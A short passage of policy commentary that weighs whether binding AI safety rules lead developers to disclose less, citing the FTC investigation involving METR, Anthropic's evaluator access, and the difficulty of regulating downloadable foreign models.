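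Hard rules might also lead companies to disclose less. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one. And because the FTC's investigation includes METR, a developer might worry that anything it shows an evaluator could end up with a regulator. The investigation evidently did not stop Anthropic, which announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its demands. But that is only one company, and it had promised the access a month earlier. Companies may also disclose less when disclosure is voluntary. Zhu cites an index that found developers becoming less transparent after an early improvement, and the latest decline it recorded came before SB 53 took effect.

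The objection about foreign developers is strongest for models that people can download. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells there, wherever it trains its models, and American companies have signed the code because they want European customers. A Chinese developer with no European business has much less to lose, and officials can't recall copies of its model from people's computers. National rules are therefore unlikely to slow the whole world down, but that is a poor reason to let a domestic company run dangerous tests on a badly sealed network, because the people it might harm are no safer if a foreign company does the same.
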